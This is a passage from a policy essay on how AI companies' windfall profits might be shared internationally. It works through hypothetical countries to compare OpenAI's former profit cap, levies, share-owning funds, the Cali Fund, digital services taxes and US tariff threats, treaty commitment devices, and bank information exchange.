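*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a reason for companies to sign the clause together. In its model of a race between developers, signatories have less to gain from racing because each knows that the winner will keep less of the prize. The model also treats windfall profits as a remote possibility, so, like the original argument, it will no longer apply once those profits look likely.

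### The end of OpenAI's profit cap

The closest thing to a working Windfall Clause was OpenAI's profit cap. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Any returns above investors' limits would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. Dennis and colleagues found in early 2025 that no other company in the AI supply chain had a structure that obliged it to hand over profit above a threshold.

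OpenAI removed the cap on 28 October 2025, when it converted the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth around $130 billion at the time, and the right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. The cap had made it harder to attract investors. In May 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that the cap made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AI, but not with many strong competitors.

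Whether the public lost when OpenAI replaced its profit caps with a 26% stake for the non-profit depends on how much the company eventually earns. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps would have let investors and staff take $500 billion in total. If OpenAI paid out $600 billion over its life, the non-profit would have received $100 billion under the caps, and would receive $156 billion from its stake. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received $4.5 trillion under the caps, and would receive $1.3 trillion from its stake. The non-profit therefore does better under the new arrangement if profits are ordinary, but it gave up most of its claim on extreme profits, which the caps were meant to secure.

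The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and obtained some conditions, but no foreign government had a say in it. L had no claim under the cap and still has none, because the foundation's board chooses which causes to support.

### A levy paid into a common fund

A treaty could make the payment compulsory. If H and other members agreed to charge AI companies 5% of their worldwide profit and pass the money to a fund, the example company would pay $3 billion a year. If H let the company deduct the levy from the profit that H taxes at 21%, H would lose $630 million of revenue and the company would bear the other $2.37 billion.

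L's share depends entirely on the rule for dividing the money.

| Rule for dividing $3 billion | L's share | L receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally among 100 poorer countries | 1% | $30 million |
| By population, all countries | 2% | $60 million |
| By the company's sales | 5% | $150 million |
| By population, poorer countries only | 10% | $300 million |

L has a large population, so it prefers the last rule by a wide margin. A poor country with one million people would get less than $2 million under that rule but $30 million under an equal split. In a negotiation with one vote per country, small states could easily outvote L. Dividing the money by sales would send half of it back to H, which would defeat much of the purpose.

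L would get $300 million, which is more than twice its revenue from Amount A but less than the $500 million it would get from a 5% tax on gross payments. It also would not need to audit anyone to collect the money.

Dennis and colleagues sketch a looser version, in which governments and AI developers both contribute to a multilateral fund that makes grants, perhaps for the infrastructure people need to use AI. They think one fund would have more legitimacy than separate national programmes and would save each country from designing its own. They also point out that money is more flexible than donated computing power or free access to a model, because recipients can spend it on things unrelated to AI.

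Any version would need the AI companies' home countries to join. If H stayed out, the other members could charge the levy only on profit they already had the right to tax, and L has no right to tax the example company's profit.

### A fund that owns shares

An international fund could own part of the companies instead of taxing their profit. Dennis and colleagues describe a public body that buys shares along the AI supply chain and distributes the dividends internationally. Its income would rise with the value of the companies, and so presumably with the disruption they cause. If the example company tripled its profit by replacing call-center workers in L, the fund's stake would be worth roughly three times as much when L needed the money.

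But a purchased stake is a much weaker way of sharing gains than it looks. The example company has $50.6 billion of profit after tax. If investors value it at 25 times that amount, 5% of the shares cost about $63 billion. If the company pays out 40% of its after-tax profit, the stake earns $1 billion a year in dividends, and L's tenth of that is about $100 million. A fund that borrowed the $63 billion at 4% would owe $2.5 billion a year in interest, so it would lose money unless the share price kept rising.

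The market price of shares in AI companies already includes the profits that investors expect, so a fund that pays that price gains only if the companies do better than expected, although it does get the insurance. To transfer existing gains, the companies or their home governments would have to give the fund the shares. The fund would also need an exemption from H's tax on dividends paid abroad, which could otherwise take up to 15% of them under a treaty on the OECD model.

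*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a broader plan centred on wide ownership. One or more ordinary companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, under government regulation. Shareholders could come from anywhere and include rival governments, though a single country might be limited to 20% of the shares. A company could issue several classes of share with the same claim on profit but between one and 1,000 votes per share, so that foreigners could share the gains without controlling the technology.

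Bostrom defends the plan mainly against nationalisation, comparing the two by their Gini coefficients. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from zero when everyone has the same to nearly one when a single person has everything. If the US government owned AGI and every American benefited equally, 4.2% of the world's people would share all the gains, giving a coefficient of about 0.96. He roughly estimates the coefficient for share ownership worldwide at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which makes open investment somewhat less unequal than an American state project.

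Bostrom more or less admits that this is a low standard. He acknowledges that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, and he doubts that the people who now hold power would accept anything more inclusive. He suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for people in poorer countries, but L's government would first have to raise the money. If it invested $1 billion in the example company on the terms above, it would receive about $16 million a year in dividends.

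The plan could also make a levy harder to impose. Bostrom wants the host government to promise not to nationalise the company or impose special punitive taxes on it, because investors need to trust that they will keep their shares. He expects ordinary taxes on profits and dividends to spread the gains further, but under present treaties L collects none of the tax on profits.

### Payments for seabed minerals

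Governments have already agreed to share money from some seabed minerals. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, a coastal country controls the minerals on its continental shelf, even where the shelf extends more than 200 nautical miles from shore. In return for recognition of that right, countries with wide shelves accepted Article 82, which requires them to pay for what they produce beyond 200 miles.

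A country pays nothing on the first five years of production at each site. In the sixth year it pays 1% of the value or volume of production, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth year, where it stays. The payments go through the International Seabed Authority, which must divide them fairly among the convention's members, with particular regard to the poorest and landlocked countries. A developing country pays nothing on a mineral of which it is a net importer.

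These payments are compulsory for members, but no country has yet made one because no commercial site beyond the line has been producing for long enough. The most likely first case is Bay du Nord, an oil project about 500 kilometres off Newfoundland, where production may begin in the early 2030s. Canada's first payment would then fall due in the second half of that decade, more than fifty years after governments agreed on the rate.

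An AI treaty could borrow the rising rate, but would have to be careful about copying the tax base and the five free years. The charge applies to the value of production, so it has the same drawback as a tax on gross payments. At 7% of revenue, the example company would owe $14 billion a year, or 23% of its profit. If every new model counted as a new site, a company that replaced its models every year or two would never leave the free period.

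Article 82 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea shows that governments will accept a binding payment when they get something they want from the same treaty. Countries with wide continental shelves got rights to the minerals there. Countries that are home to AI companies already have those companies, so negotiators would have to offer them something else, such as cooperation on AI safety.

### The Cali Fund

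The Cali Fund is a closer match for AI because it asks companies to pay for using information. Public databases hold genetic sequences from plants, animals and microbes, and anyone can use them for free to develop a medicine or a crop. At a 2024 UN biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia, governments agreed that companies profiting from this data should contribute to conservation. The indicative rate is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue, and payment is voluntary.

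The fund opened in February 2025. Its designers had mentioned a possible $1 billion a year. By October 2026 it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The money came from two British firms and a Belgian one, and two more companies had promised another $3,571.

Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told the news agency AFP that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. Governments were supposed to encourage payment through their own laws, but a policy adviser at another organisation could find no country that had passed such a law or was even discussing one. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend their money. And they want national governments to recognise the fund's certificate of payment so that they don't have to pay twice for the same data, a form of double taxation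 that no treaty prevents.

The pharmaceutical industry's trade federation goes further and argues that the fund misunderstands how companies use the data to discover medicines. The underlying dispute is over whether companies should pay on all their revenue or only on the products that use genetic data. The conference's president put this question to ministers when governments met again in Yerevan in October 2026, according to the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*. A levy on AI profits would raise the same question for Microsoft or Alphabet, which sell AI bundled with older products.

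At the Cali Fund's rates, the example company would owe $600 million based on its profit or $200 million based on its revenue. If it could choose, it would pay based on revenue, which gives the smaller amount for any company with a profit margin above 10%. But as long as payment is voluntary, it would realistically pay close to nothing.

Landry thinks it is too early to call the fund a failure, and it could do better if large countries pass laws to support it. Compulsory national charges can feed an international fund. Since 2006, France has required airlines to pay a tax on tickets and has used part of the revenue to support Unitaid, an agency that buys medicines for poorer countries.

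### Who decides and who is paid

The negotiators in Yerevan put far more work into dividing the Cali Fund's money than the fund's size so far justifies. The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, sets out an interim formula that would give half of the fund to developing countries and economies in transition. They would share 20% of that half equally, 10% according to income per person, with more for poorer countries, and 70% according to an index of each country's importance for biodiversity.

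The other half of the fund would support indigenous peoples and local communities, with nine-tenths of that half going to those in developing countries and economies in transition. The money could go through national authorities or directly to institutions that the communities choose. Under the draft, the fund's steering committee could not use the formula before the next conference unless the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received.

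An AI fund could copy the mixture. If it shared a fifth of the $3 billion equally among 100 poorer countries and the rest by their population, L would get $246 million. That is $54 million less than it would get under a pure population rule, but many more small countries would have a reason to vote for the treaty.

Paying individuals directly is attractive where people don't trust their government with the money. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a trust whose assets would belong to all of humanity. It would pay a basic income to the poorest people first and increase that income as the trust's own income grew. But nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, so $3 billion a year would give each of them only a little over $4. Paying each of them a dollar a day would take about $255 billion a year, or 5% of $5.1 trillion in profit.

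At today's scale, the money would do more if a government spent it on something people cannot buy individually, such as a power line or a retraining programme, or if the fund paid only a small group. With $3 billion, the fund could give $500 a year to six million people who had lost their jobs. But it would have to decide who qualified, and displaced workers in L may be harder to identify than poor ones.

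Who controls the money matters at least as much as the formula. O'Keefe and colleagues want whoever distributes it to be effective, accountable and legitimate, while keeping AI developers comfortable enough to sign. These aims conflict, because a developer will be most comfortable if it controls the spending. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the Clause would for this reason mostly benefit company managers, who would gain influence over huge sums that would otherwise belong to shareholders. Governments that pay will want votes in proportion to their contributions, as at the World Bank, while those that receive will prefer one vote each, as at the UN General Assembly. If recipients such as L get too much of what they want, payers such as H may stop paying.

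### The foreign aid record

H could skip the fund, tax its AI companies and give more foreign aid. Dennis and colleagues regard this as the most straightforward option, since the institutions already exist. It also has the longest record, but that record is poor. The UN adopted its aid target of 0.7% of national income in 1970. OECD donors gave 0.37% on average in 2023, and only five of the 31 exceeded the target. Only four exceeded it in 2024, when total aid also shrank, and in 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency.

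Rich countries have also broken funding promises made for a specific purpose. They pledged at least $20 billion a year for nature in developing countries by 2025 but missed the target, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). Delegates in Yerevan pointed to a 27% fall in environmental funding for 2026 to 2030.

If H gave away 0.37% of the example company's $60 billion profit, matching the average share of national income that OECD donors gave in 2023, it would spend $222 million a year, and L's tenth would be $22 million. A 5% levy would raise more than thirteen times as much. H's legislature would have to agree to share AI profits at a rate far above the share of national income that any OECD donor gave that year.

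A levy could be harder to stop than aid, and that might make up for some of this. Aid competes with hospitals and pensions in every annual budget, and governments can cut it without breaking a law. If H's tax office collected the levy from the company and a treaty required H to pass it on, H's government could stop the payments only by breaking or leaving the treaty, which would be more conspicuous than cutting aid.

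## Digital services taxes and US retaliation

A levy that H collects for other countries works only if H joins the agreement and stays in it. Some governments have stopped waiting for the United States to agree to share the tax on its technology companies, and now tax those companies under their own laws. The US has tried to stop them, mostly with tariffs.

### Two per cent of British revenue

A digital services tax applies to the revenue a large company earns from a country's users, even if the company has no office there. Governments designed it as a tax on revenue so that income tax treaties would not restrict it, but as a result the company usually can't credit it against its income tax at home.

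In 2020, Britain introduced a 2% tax on revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces. A corporate group owes the tax if it earns more than £500 million a year from these activities worldwide and more than £25 million of that from British users. The first £25 million of British revenue is exempt, so a search company with £1.025 billion of British revenue owes £20 million. The tax raised roughly £800 million in 2024–25. *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants* (Ingham, 2026) discusses the tax from the point of view of British exporters.

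The British tax also deals with the main objection to taxing revenue. A company with a thin margin can choose to pay 80% of its profit instead of 2% of its revenue. A company with a 1% margin would then pay 0.8% of its revenue, and one making a loss would pay nothing.

However, taxes like this were not written for AI. An ordinary chatbot subscription, or a firm's payment for access to a model, does not fit any of the three British categories well, so L would have to write a broader law. A 3% tax on all of the example company's sales in L would raise $300 million a year, more than twice L's revenue from Amount A. The same tax in R would raise $1.8 billion a year.

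Sources disagree about who ends up paying digital services taxes. *The US Threat to Global Tax Reform*, by ICRICT, a commission of economists and former officials that also took part in the UN talks, argues that the taxes fall on monopoly profit because serving one more user costs a digital company almost nothing. The technology lobby CCIA says that sellers, app developers and advertisers end up paying. Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2% in 2020, which supports the lobby's claim, at least for marketplaces. ICRICT's argument is also weaker for AI, because every answer uses computing power.

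### From trade investigations to section 899

The US first responded with investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory. The office opened a case against France's 3% tax in July 2019 and ten more in June 2020. It announced 25% tariffs on French handbags and cosmetics, and later on goods from six other countries, but suspended them before collecting anything. In October 2021 Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the UK promised to drop their taxes once Pillar One took effect, and the US cancelled the tariffs. Pillar One never took effect, so those governments kept their taxes.

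In February 2025 President Trump told his trade officials to consider reopening the cases against digital services taxes. India abolished its 6% tax on online advertising that April. In May the House of Representatives passed a tax bill containing section 899, which would have raised US taxes on investors and companies from countries whose taxes the US considered unfair, including digital services taxes and the undertaxed profits rule. The extra tax on dividends and other US income would have started at five percentage points and risen by five each year, up to 20 points above the statutory rate.

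Section 899 was a serious threat to a rich country. Suppose H is the United States, and investors in R receive $40 billion a year in dividends from H. Section 899 would have cost them $2 billion in the first year and $4 billion in the second, more than the $1.8 billion that R could collect from the example company. The threat to L would have been much smaller, because few people there own American shares.

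Congress dropped section 899 after the 28 June 2025 deal on the minimum tax. The deal did not require other countries to give up their digital services taxes.

Canada's 3% digital services tax became law in June 2024 and applied to revenue back to 2022, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and two days later Canada announced that it would withdraw it. The US buys about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports, so the government could not easily resist. The talks resumed, but the US still raised its tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35% on 1 August.

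### Threats and new taxes in 2026

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. He replaced them with a 10% global tariff under a law that allows such tariffs for only 150 days, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026).

The threats over digital taxes continued anyway. In April Trump said he might "impose a big tariff on the UK" (Lacey 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*, written for the campaign group Tax Justice UK). On 14 June he threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne, according to the Taiwanese news page 鉅亨網's *#數位稅 新聞*. On 26 June he extended the threat to all goods from any country that imposed such a tax on American companies, and said the tariff would override trade deals, "whether implemented, signed, or not". The EU had ratified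 its trade deal with the US the day before (Stan 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*).

Trump promised to impose the tariff immediately, but the Supreme Court's ruling made that harder. A Section 301 case has a firmer legal basis but takes time. The US is willing to use one. In November 2026, the Office of the US Trade Representative found against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). *'Tide is turning'* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that more investigations are planned, including one into "digital discrimination".

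More than a dozen countries have digital services taxes. France, Italy and Spain still charge theirs, and Britain still had one when the June threat came. On 21 November António Costa, who chairs EU leaders' meetings, proposed adding a 3% tax across the EU. It would apply to companies with more than €750 million of worldwide revenue and €50 million of digital revenue in the EU, and would raise around €5.9 billion a year for the EU budget, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services*. The tax would cover online advertising, marketplaces and the sale of user data, so it would miss most AI revenue too.

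After the leaders met on 26 November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the tax had "broad support" (The Brussels Times, *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*, 2026). But Ireland and Malta oppose it, Sweden objects to new EU-wide taxes on principle, and any one government can block an EU tax. Negotiators hope to discuss the legislation in 2027 (EconoTimes, *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034*, 2026).

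### When R and L can afford to tax

A small example shows why a country might yield to retaliation when it acts alone but resist when others join it. Suppose R and L each consider the 3% tax. The example company would pay it out of profit, and all its owners live in H, so H would lose whatever R and L collect.

H threatens R and L each with a tariff. The tariff on R would cost R $3 billion a year in lost exports. It would also cost H $1 billion, because H's consumers would pay more for imports than H's treasury would collect. The tariff on L would cost L $0.8 billion and H $0.1 billion. In the last row of the table, R and L respond with their own tariffs, which cost H another $3 billion, R $0.5 billion and L $0.1 billion.

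| Situation | H | R | L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody taxes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R taxes alone and H imposes its tariff | −$2.8 billion | −$1.2 billion | 0 |
| L taxes alone and H imposes its tariff | −$0.4 billion | 0 | −$0.5 billion |
| Both tax and H does nothing | −$2.1 billion | +$1.8 billion | +$0.3 billion |
| Both tax and H imposes both tariffs | −$3.2 billion | −$1.2 billion | −$0.5 billion |
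| Both tax, H imposes both tariffs, and R and L respond | −$6.2 billion | −$1.7 billion | −$0.6 billion |

If R expects H to carry out its threat and keep the tariff in place, R is $1.2 billion a year better off without the tax. The same is true of L, with a smaller gain. H then gets what it wants without imposing any tariff, so it loses very little by making threats as long as people believe them.

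R and L gain from taxing at the same time only if this persuades H to hold back. If H can impose two tariffs as easily as one, each country loses as much as it would have lost by taxing alone.

Joint countermeasures can do that by making a trade war more expensive for H. Without them, the two tariffs cost H $1.1 billion a year, and H saves $2.1 billion a year once R and L drop their taxes. H would recover the cost of a year of tariffs about six months after R and L give way. With countermeasures, a year of tariffs costs H $4.1 billion, which takes almost two years to recover. H might still go ahead if it expected R and L to give way within weeks.

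Countermeasures also hurt the countries that use them. R loses $1.7 billion a year in the last row, so it will be tempted to settle separately and leave L to face H alone. A commitment that is hard to get out of would reduce that temptation. Since 2023, an EU law has let the bloc answer economic pressure on any member with tariffs or restrictions on services. A weighted majority of governments can approve the response, so Ireland could not veto it alone, although it could veto the tax. Zampano and McNeil (2026), in *Facing barbs and pressure from Trump, Europe's leaders close ranks*, report analysts' view that closer European coordination has already made it harder for Trump to deal with countries one at a time.

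R can also use access to its market as leverage. The company earns $18 billion a year on its sales in R, so it would much rather pay $1.8 billion in tax than leave. If R responded to a tariff by excluding the company from government contracts, and the company's sales in R fell by a fifth, it would lose $3.6 billion of profit, twice the tax, and would have good reason to ask H to drop the tariff. L cannot make this threat as easily because the company earns only $3 billion there and L's own businesses need the service. But R could help L by admitting more of its exports. If that replaced half of what L lost in H's market, L's loss from taxing alone would fall from $500 million to $100 million.

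The example also shows why threats can stop working. A tariff deters R only if R can avoid it by giving up the tax. If R expects to lose $1.5 billion to H's tariffs whatever it does, taxing costs it only another $1.5 billion and brings in $1.8 billion. European officials seem to be reasoning this way. "They aren't letting up, so what do we have to lose?" one diplomat said in the Politico report that Raw Story summarises. In July 2026 Trump had put new tariffs on 60 trading partners over forced labour, an issue unrelated to digital taxes (Lawder (2026), in *USTR’s Greer says Trump’s latest tariffs won’t have an economic impact*).

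Britain fits the example less well, since it had kept its tax for six years without belonging to any bloc. It most likely did so because its government did not think the US would carry out the threat. Canada faced the same threat with far more of its exports at stake.

ICRICT recommends going ahead without the US, which it calls "Multilateralism Minus One". Its example is the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asian trade agreement. The comparison is imperfect because members of a trade agreement gain by trading with each other, whether or not the US takes part. A tax agreement without the US would still try to tax US companies, so its members must be able to withstand US retaliation.

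### What H might want in return

Even if H cannot be forced to accept a treaty, it might accept one in return for a concession. The most obvious concession is an end to scattered national taxes. If every foreign country charged the example company 3% of its sales, the company would pay $3 billion a year under dozens of different laws. Amount A would cost it about $1 billion if every market country had L's 25% rate and Z provided the relief. The company would save about $2 billion a year and file one return.

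The 2021 bargain over Pillar One offered roughly this, but it never came to a vote in the US Senate. H has little reason to accept such an offer if it can use tariffs to get the national taxes removed without giving anything in return. R and L therefore need taxes they can sustain before they have much to trade. They would also have to promise not to replace the old taxes with new ones. The EU proposal is not encouraging on this point, because companies would pay the new charge on top of the French, Italian and Spanish taxes.

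Stable rules may matter more to AI companies than to advertising companies, because AI companies have to commit money to data centers and training years before they earn a profit. A treaty could fix the tax base and the maximum rate for ten years. Investors might accept a moderate tax in exchange for that stability, but only if they believed that market countries would keep to the treaty.

H might also accept money going abroad in return for help with AI safety or export controls. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues for this on the basis of American interests. The US could offer money, access to advanced models or security guarantees, and other countries could adopt safety rules, prevent dangerous AI systems from spreading or tighten controls on chip supply. The paper cites as a precedent the Marshall Plan, in which American money rebuilt Western Europe after the Second World War and also strengthened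 US alliances and export markets. It also cites "Chips for Peace", Cullen O'Keefe's proposal for a coalition whose members would regulate AI at home and receive benefits that make up for the burden.

The essay gives a further reason with no equivalent in ordinary tax negotiations. If other countries help the leading state keep a secure lead, its developers can slow down and do more safety work because no rival is close behind. Dennis and colleagues also suggest that countries could receive benefits on condition that they follow safety protocols, and could help protect AI developers' data and intellectual property.

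This is more likely to persuade H than an appeal to fairness. A government that would never give up $2.1 billion a year to help foreign finance ministries might do so for reliable control over advanced chips. But the money would go to countries that can offer something in return. R may make equipment that chip factories need, while L has no such industry and no leading AI developer. L could still offer to stop smugglers from sending chips through its ports, or to give inspectors access to its data centers, though H might not pay much for either.

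Dennis and colleagues also warn that a powerful country could use benefit sharing for coercion. If L's hospitals depended on money from H, H could threaten to stop it during an unrelated dispute, such as one over a UN vote. This gives L another reason to prefer a taxing right to a yearly grant.

### A promise that becomes cheap to break

*Sharing the AI Windfall* acknowledges a serious objection to its proposal. States keep expensive promises partly because they would lose trade, allies or security if they broke them. Very advanced AI could make the leading state so rich and well defended that it no longer depended on other countries for any of these. It could then accept their cooperation on safety, stop paying, and suffer little. Other governments may refuse a deal if they expect this, even if the leading state is sincere.

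The problem doesn't depend on such extreme technology. The US threatened tariffs a day after the EU trade deal and raised its tariff on Canada a month after Canada gave up its tax. Both moves make American promises less valuable now. French President Emmanuel Macron accuses the US of breaking the tax agreements it made through the OECD, according to Charter 97's *Politico* (2026). Market countries can break promises too. L could take the money and do nothing about smuggled chips, or bring back its digital services tax under another name.

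The essay suggests several ways to make promises more credible, including escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and gives it to the other side if the owner breaks the deal. Suppose H agrees to pay R and L $2.1 billion a year and deposits two years of payments, or $4.2 billion. If H stops paying, R and L get the deposit and have two years to adjust. The deposit would have to be somewhere H could not freeze it, which rules out a bank in H.

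Escrow of this size would not stop a determined government from leaving. At a 5% interest rate, a perpetual payment of $2.1 billion a year is worth $42 billion today, so H would give up $4.2 billion to escape a much larger obligation. The deposit would also become a weaker deterrent as AI profits grow. If the promised payments grew tenfold with profits, $4.2 billion would cover only about ten weeks of them. Depositing shares in the AI company would solve this second problem, since their value should rise with its profits, but H's parliament could cancel the shares by law.

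Staged payments limit what each side can lose. H could pay every three months, and R and L could renew their export controls for three months at a time. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes small, reversible steps for the same reason. L could also keep its digital services tax in law at a rate of zero, which would return to 3% automatically if H missed a payment. Canada had no such protection after it withdrew its tax.

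Staging depends on both sides wanting the next stage. It works well against a government tempted by a quick gain but badly against one that no longer needs anything from its partners. Some concessions also can't be divided into stages. For example, if R hands over a technical secret, it can't take it back when the payments stop.

If the treaty fixes penalties in advance, countries won't have to argue over how to respond to a violation. For example, it could require R and L to each charge 10% on the company's sales if H stops paying. Together they would collect $7 billion a year, more than three times what H saved, without H's help. R's government would find it easier to apply a penalty that its parliament had already approved than to start a trade war. But by then R and L might depend so heavily on H's AI that they would not dare to impose the penalty.

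All of these measures are strongest while the leading state still needs foreign customers and suppliers. American AI companies clearly need them now, since they rely on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. L should therefore ask for more of the money early and spend some of it on things that last, such as power stations, which H cannot take back if it later stops paying.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes such benefits from shared power, such as giving other states a say in how the most advanced models are used. A veto would protect those states better than a promise of money, provided that H could not ignore it. H would presumably demand far more in return, and the essay leaves open how any commitment could survive once H had a decisive lead.

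### China as the other home country

China is home to most of the leading AI developers outside the United States, but a tax bargain with China would be quite different from one with the US. Many models from China's best-known developers are free to download, so China would give up less revenue than the US by accepting a treaty, and L would gain less from China's membership. American developers also sell little in China, so China has less reason than R to want a right to tax them.

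China's government has been more willing than the US to take part in tax negotiations, including the UN talks that the US left. It objects to being singled out, and ICRICT quotes a Chinese statement at the OECD that targeting one country "is a violation of the principle of fair competition". China would find a tax with the same thresholds for every company easier to accept than one aimed at a few named firms, although large Chinese platforms such as TikTok would have to pay it too.

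China is also harder to threaten. R and L have to act together to make H's tariffs expensive for H, but China could do that alone by restricting exports of the rare earths that foreign manufacturers need. A treaty would need to offer China something it wanted, because tariffs from market countries would probably not be enough.

In a bargain over safety, China could be asked to give up much more than tax revenue. *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers a deal in which China stops developing the most advanced systems and the US shares the benefits of its own. China would worry that the US might break its promise and leave it with nothing. The essay suggests that China might pause its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the US broke the deal. This would protect China only if it could still catch up, which a long pause would make harder. China might therefore insist on shared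 control, whereas L would accept money.

The rivalry could help L a little. Dennis and colleagues note that Trump administration officials want American AI to spread abroad to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets. If L can buy from either country, it can ask both for better terms than a sole supplier would have to offer.

The rivalry also makes each home country reluctant to join first. H would not want a Chinese competitor to escape a levy that its own company had to pay. The treaty could include a condition that it takes effect only after both countries ratify it. That would remove the worry but give each country a veto.

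## Information exchange and the problem of finding AI profit

Even if the United States and China both ratified a treaty, tax authorities would still have to find out what each company owed. Governments faced a simpler version of this problem with hidden bank accounts. Until the 2010s, a rich Dane could keep savings in Switzerland and leave the interest off her tax return with little risk of being caught. Denmark had the right to tax the interest but usually didn't know the account existed.

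### The American threat to foreign banks

The United States fought bank secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a financial penalty. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, requires foreign banks and investment funds to give the US Internal Revenue Service information about their American customers, including names, balances and payments. A bank that refuses may lose 30% of its income from the US, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA)* (2022). If a Swiss bank earned $100 million a year in interest on American bonds, refusing could cost it $30 million, which might well exceed its profit from American customers. Almost all foreign institutions agreed to report.

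Privacy laws in many countries prohibited banks from reporting directly to the IRS, so the US signed agreements with 113 governments. Under one version, which the Congressional Research Service describes, banks report to their own government, which passes the data to the IRS.

*The Offshore World According to FATCA* (Johannesen, Reck and colleagues, 2024) finds from the reports that US taxpayers hold about $4 trillion in foreign accounts, almost half of it in tax havens. A study by de Simone, Lester and Markle finds that investment into the US from havens fell by 21% between 2012 and 2015, which suggests that some of the "foreign" investors had been Americans hiding money from their own government.

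The IRS has made poor use of the information. TIGTA (2026), the US Treasury's inspector for tax administration, reports that an IRS campaign identified 405 people with large foreign balances who seemed not to have filed the required form. The IRS referred 164 of them, whose unreported balances averaged $1.3 billion, for possible examination but examined only 12, according to Bloomberg Government's *Watchdog Slams IRS Effort on Foreign-Asset Reporting Scofflaws*. Five of the 12 had to pay a total of $39.7 million in extra tax. An average balance that high may partly reflect banks' mistakes, but the IRS could find out only by examining more people.

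### The Common Reporting Standard

Other governments built a shared system. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014, banks identify accounts that belong to foreign residents and report the balances, interest, dividends and sale proceeds to their own tax authority. That authority sends the data to the owners' home countries every year. Previously, a government had to ask about a particular taxpayer and give grounds for suspicion. By 2022 the reports covered about €12.6 trillion, according to Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*

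The best evidence on the effects of automatic information exchange comes from Denmark. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, matched about 650,000 foreign bank reports a year to Danish records of income, wealth and bank transfers. To measure how much hidden money returned to Denmark, they compared transfers that Danes received from their own accounts in tax havens with payments from other people's accounts there, such as wages and fees. The two followed the same trend from 2005 to 2012. After the G20 endorsed automatic exchange in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150% relative to the others. Over half of the increase came from the richest 0.1% of taxpayers.

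The study estimates that Danes brought home about 40% of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden and began to declare another 20%. Audits could recover a further 10%. The study's headline result, a 70% fall in the offshore tax gap, includes this last 10%, which Denmark could collect but has not. The total amount of hidden wealth is less certain than the changes in behaviour, but a separate estimate from investment statistics gave a similar total.

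Boas and colleagues also looked for accounts that banks had failed to report. They examined people who moved money to or from their own foreign account in two successive years. After allowing for reports that Denmark could not match to a person, they estimate that banks sent no report for 30% of these people, and that this 30% held about 17% of the group's foreign wealth. Denmark can fine a Danish bank for failing to report, but it can't easily audit a bank in Singapore.

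Some people did not pay even when the reports were accurate. At least 16% of the foreign interest and dividends that banks reported to Denmark was missing from people's tax returns, compared with less than 1% of income that Danish banks and employers report. This is partly because the foreign data are too messy for a computer to correct tax returns automatically. Danish auditors found wrong amounts, wrong currencies and reports on people who did not live in Denmark.

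### What the bank reports miss

The system depends on havens enforcing the rules on their own banks. Parrinello cites research finding that strict enforcement by a haven increased repatriation by up to 73%, while weak enforcement had no effect. Leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man show one way around the rules. The bank could leave reporting to funds, trust companies and other firms for 81% of the wealth held by customers from participating countries. Customers controlled some of those firms, so they were in effect reporting on themselves.

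The standard also excludes real estate, precious metals and unlisted shares. Founders and early employees of private AI companies hold much of their wealth in unlisted shares. If an early employee of the example company moved to L and kept $50 million of unlisted stock, L's tax authority might not learn about it until the employee sold the shares and put the money in a foreign bank.

The largest gap in information exchange involves the United States, which receives much more information than it gives. Its FATCA agreements contain only a political commitment to reach equal exchange, according to the OECD's *Automatic Exchange of Information (AEOI)* (2025). Congress would have to pass a law before the US could collect all the data that other governments want, including account balances and the identities of the people who control companies.

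An American law that took effect in 2024 was supposed to make companies disclose their real owners, but it now applies only to foreign entities. The OECD has criticised this, and the US must report on its progress by 31 March 2027, according to the trade publication WealthBriefing. Someone in L can hold money at an American bank through an American company, and L's government may never learn of it. Other countries could threaten American banks with a withholding tax of their own, but the banks could do without most of those markets.

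### Country-by-country reports

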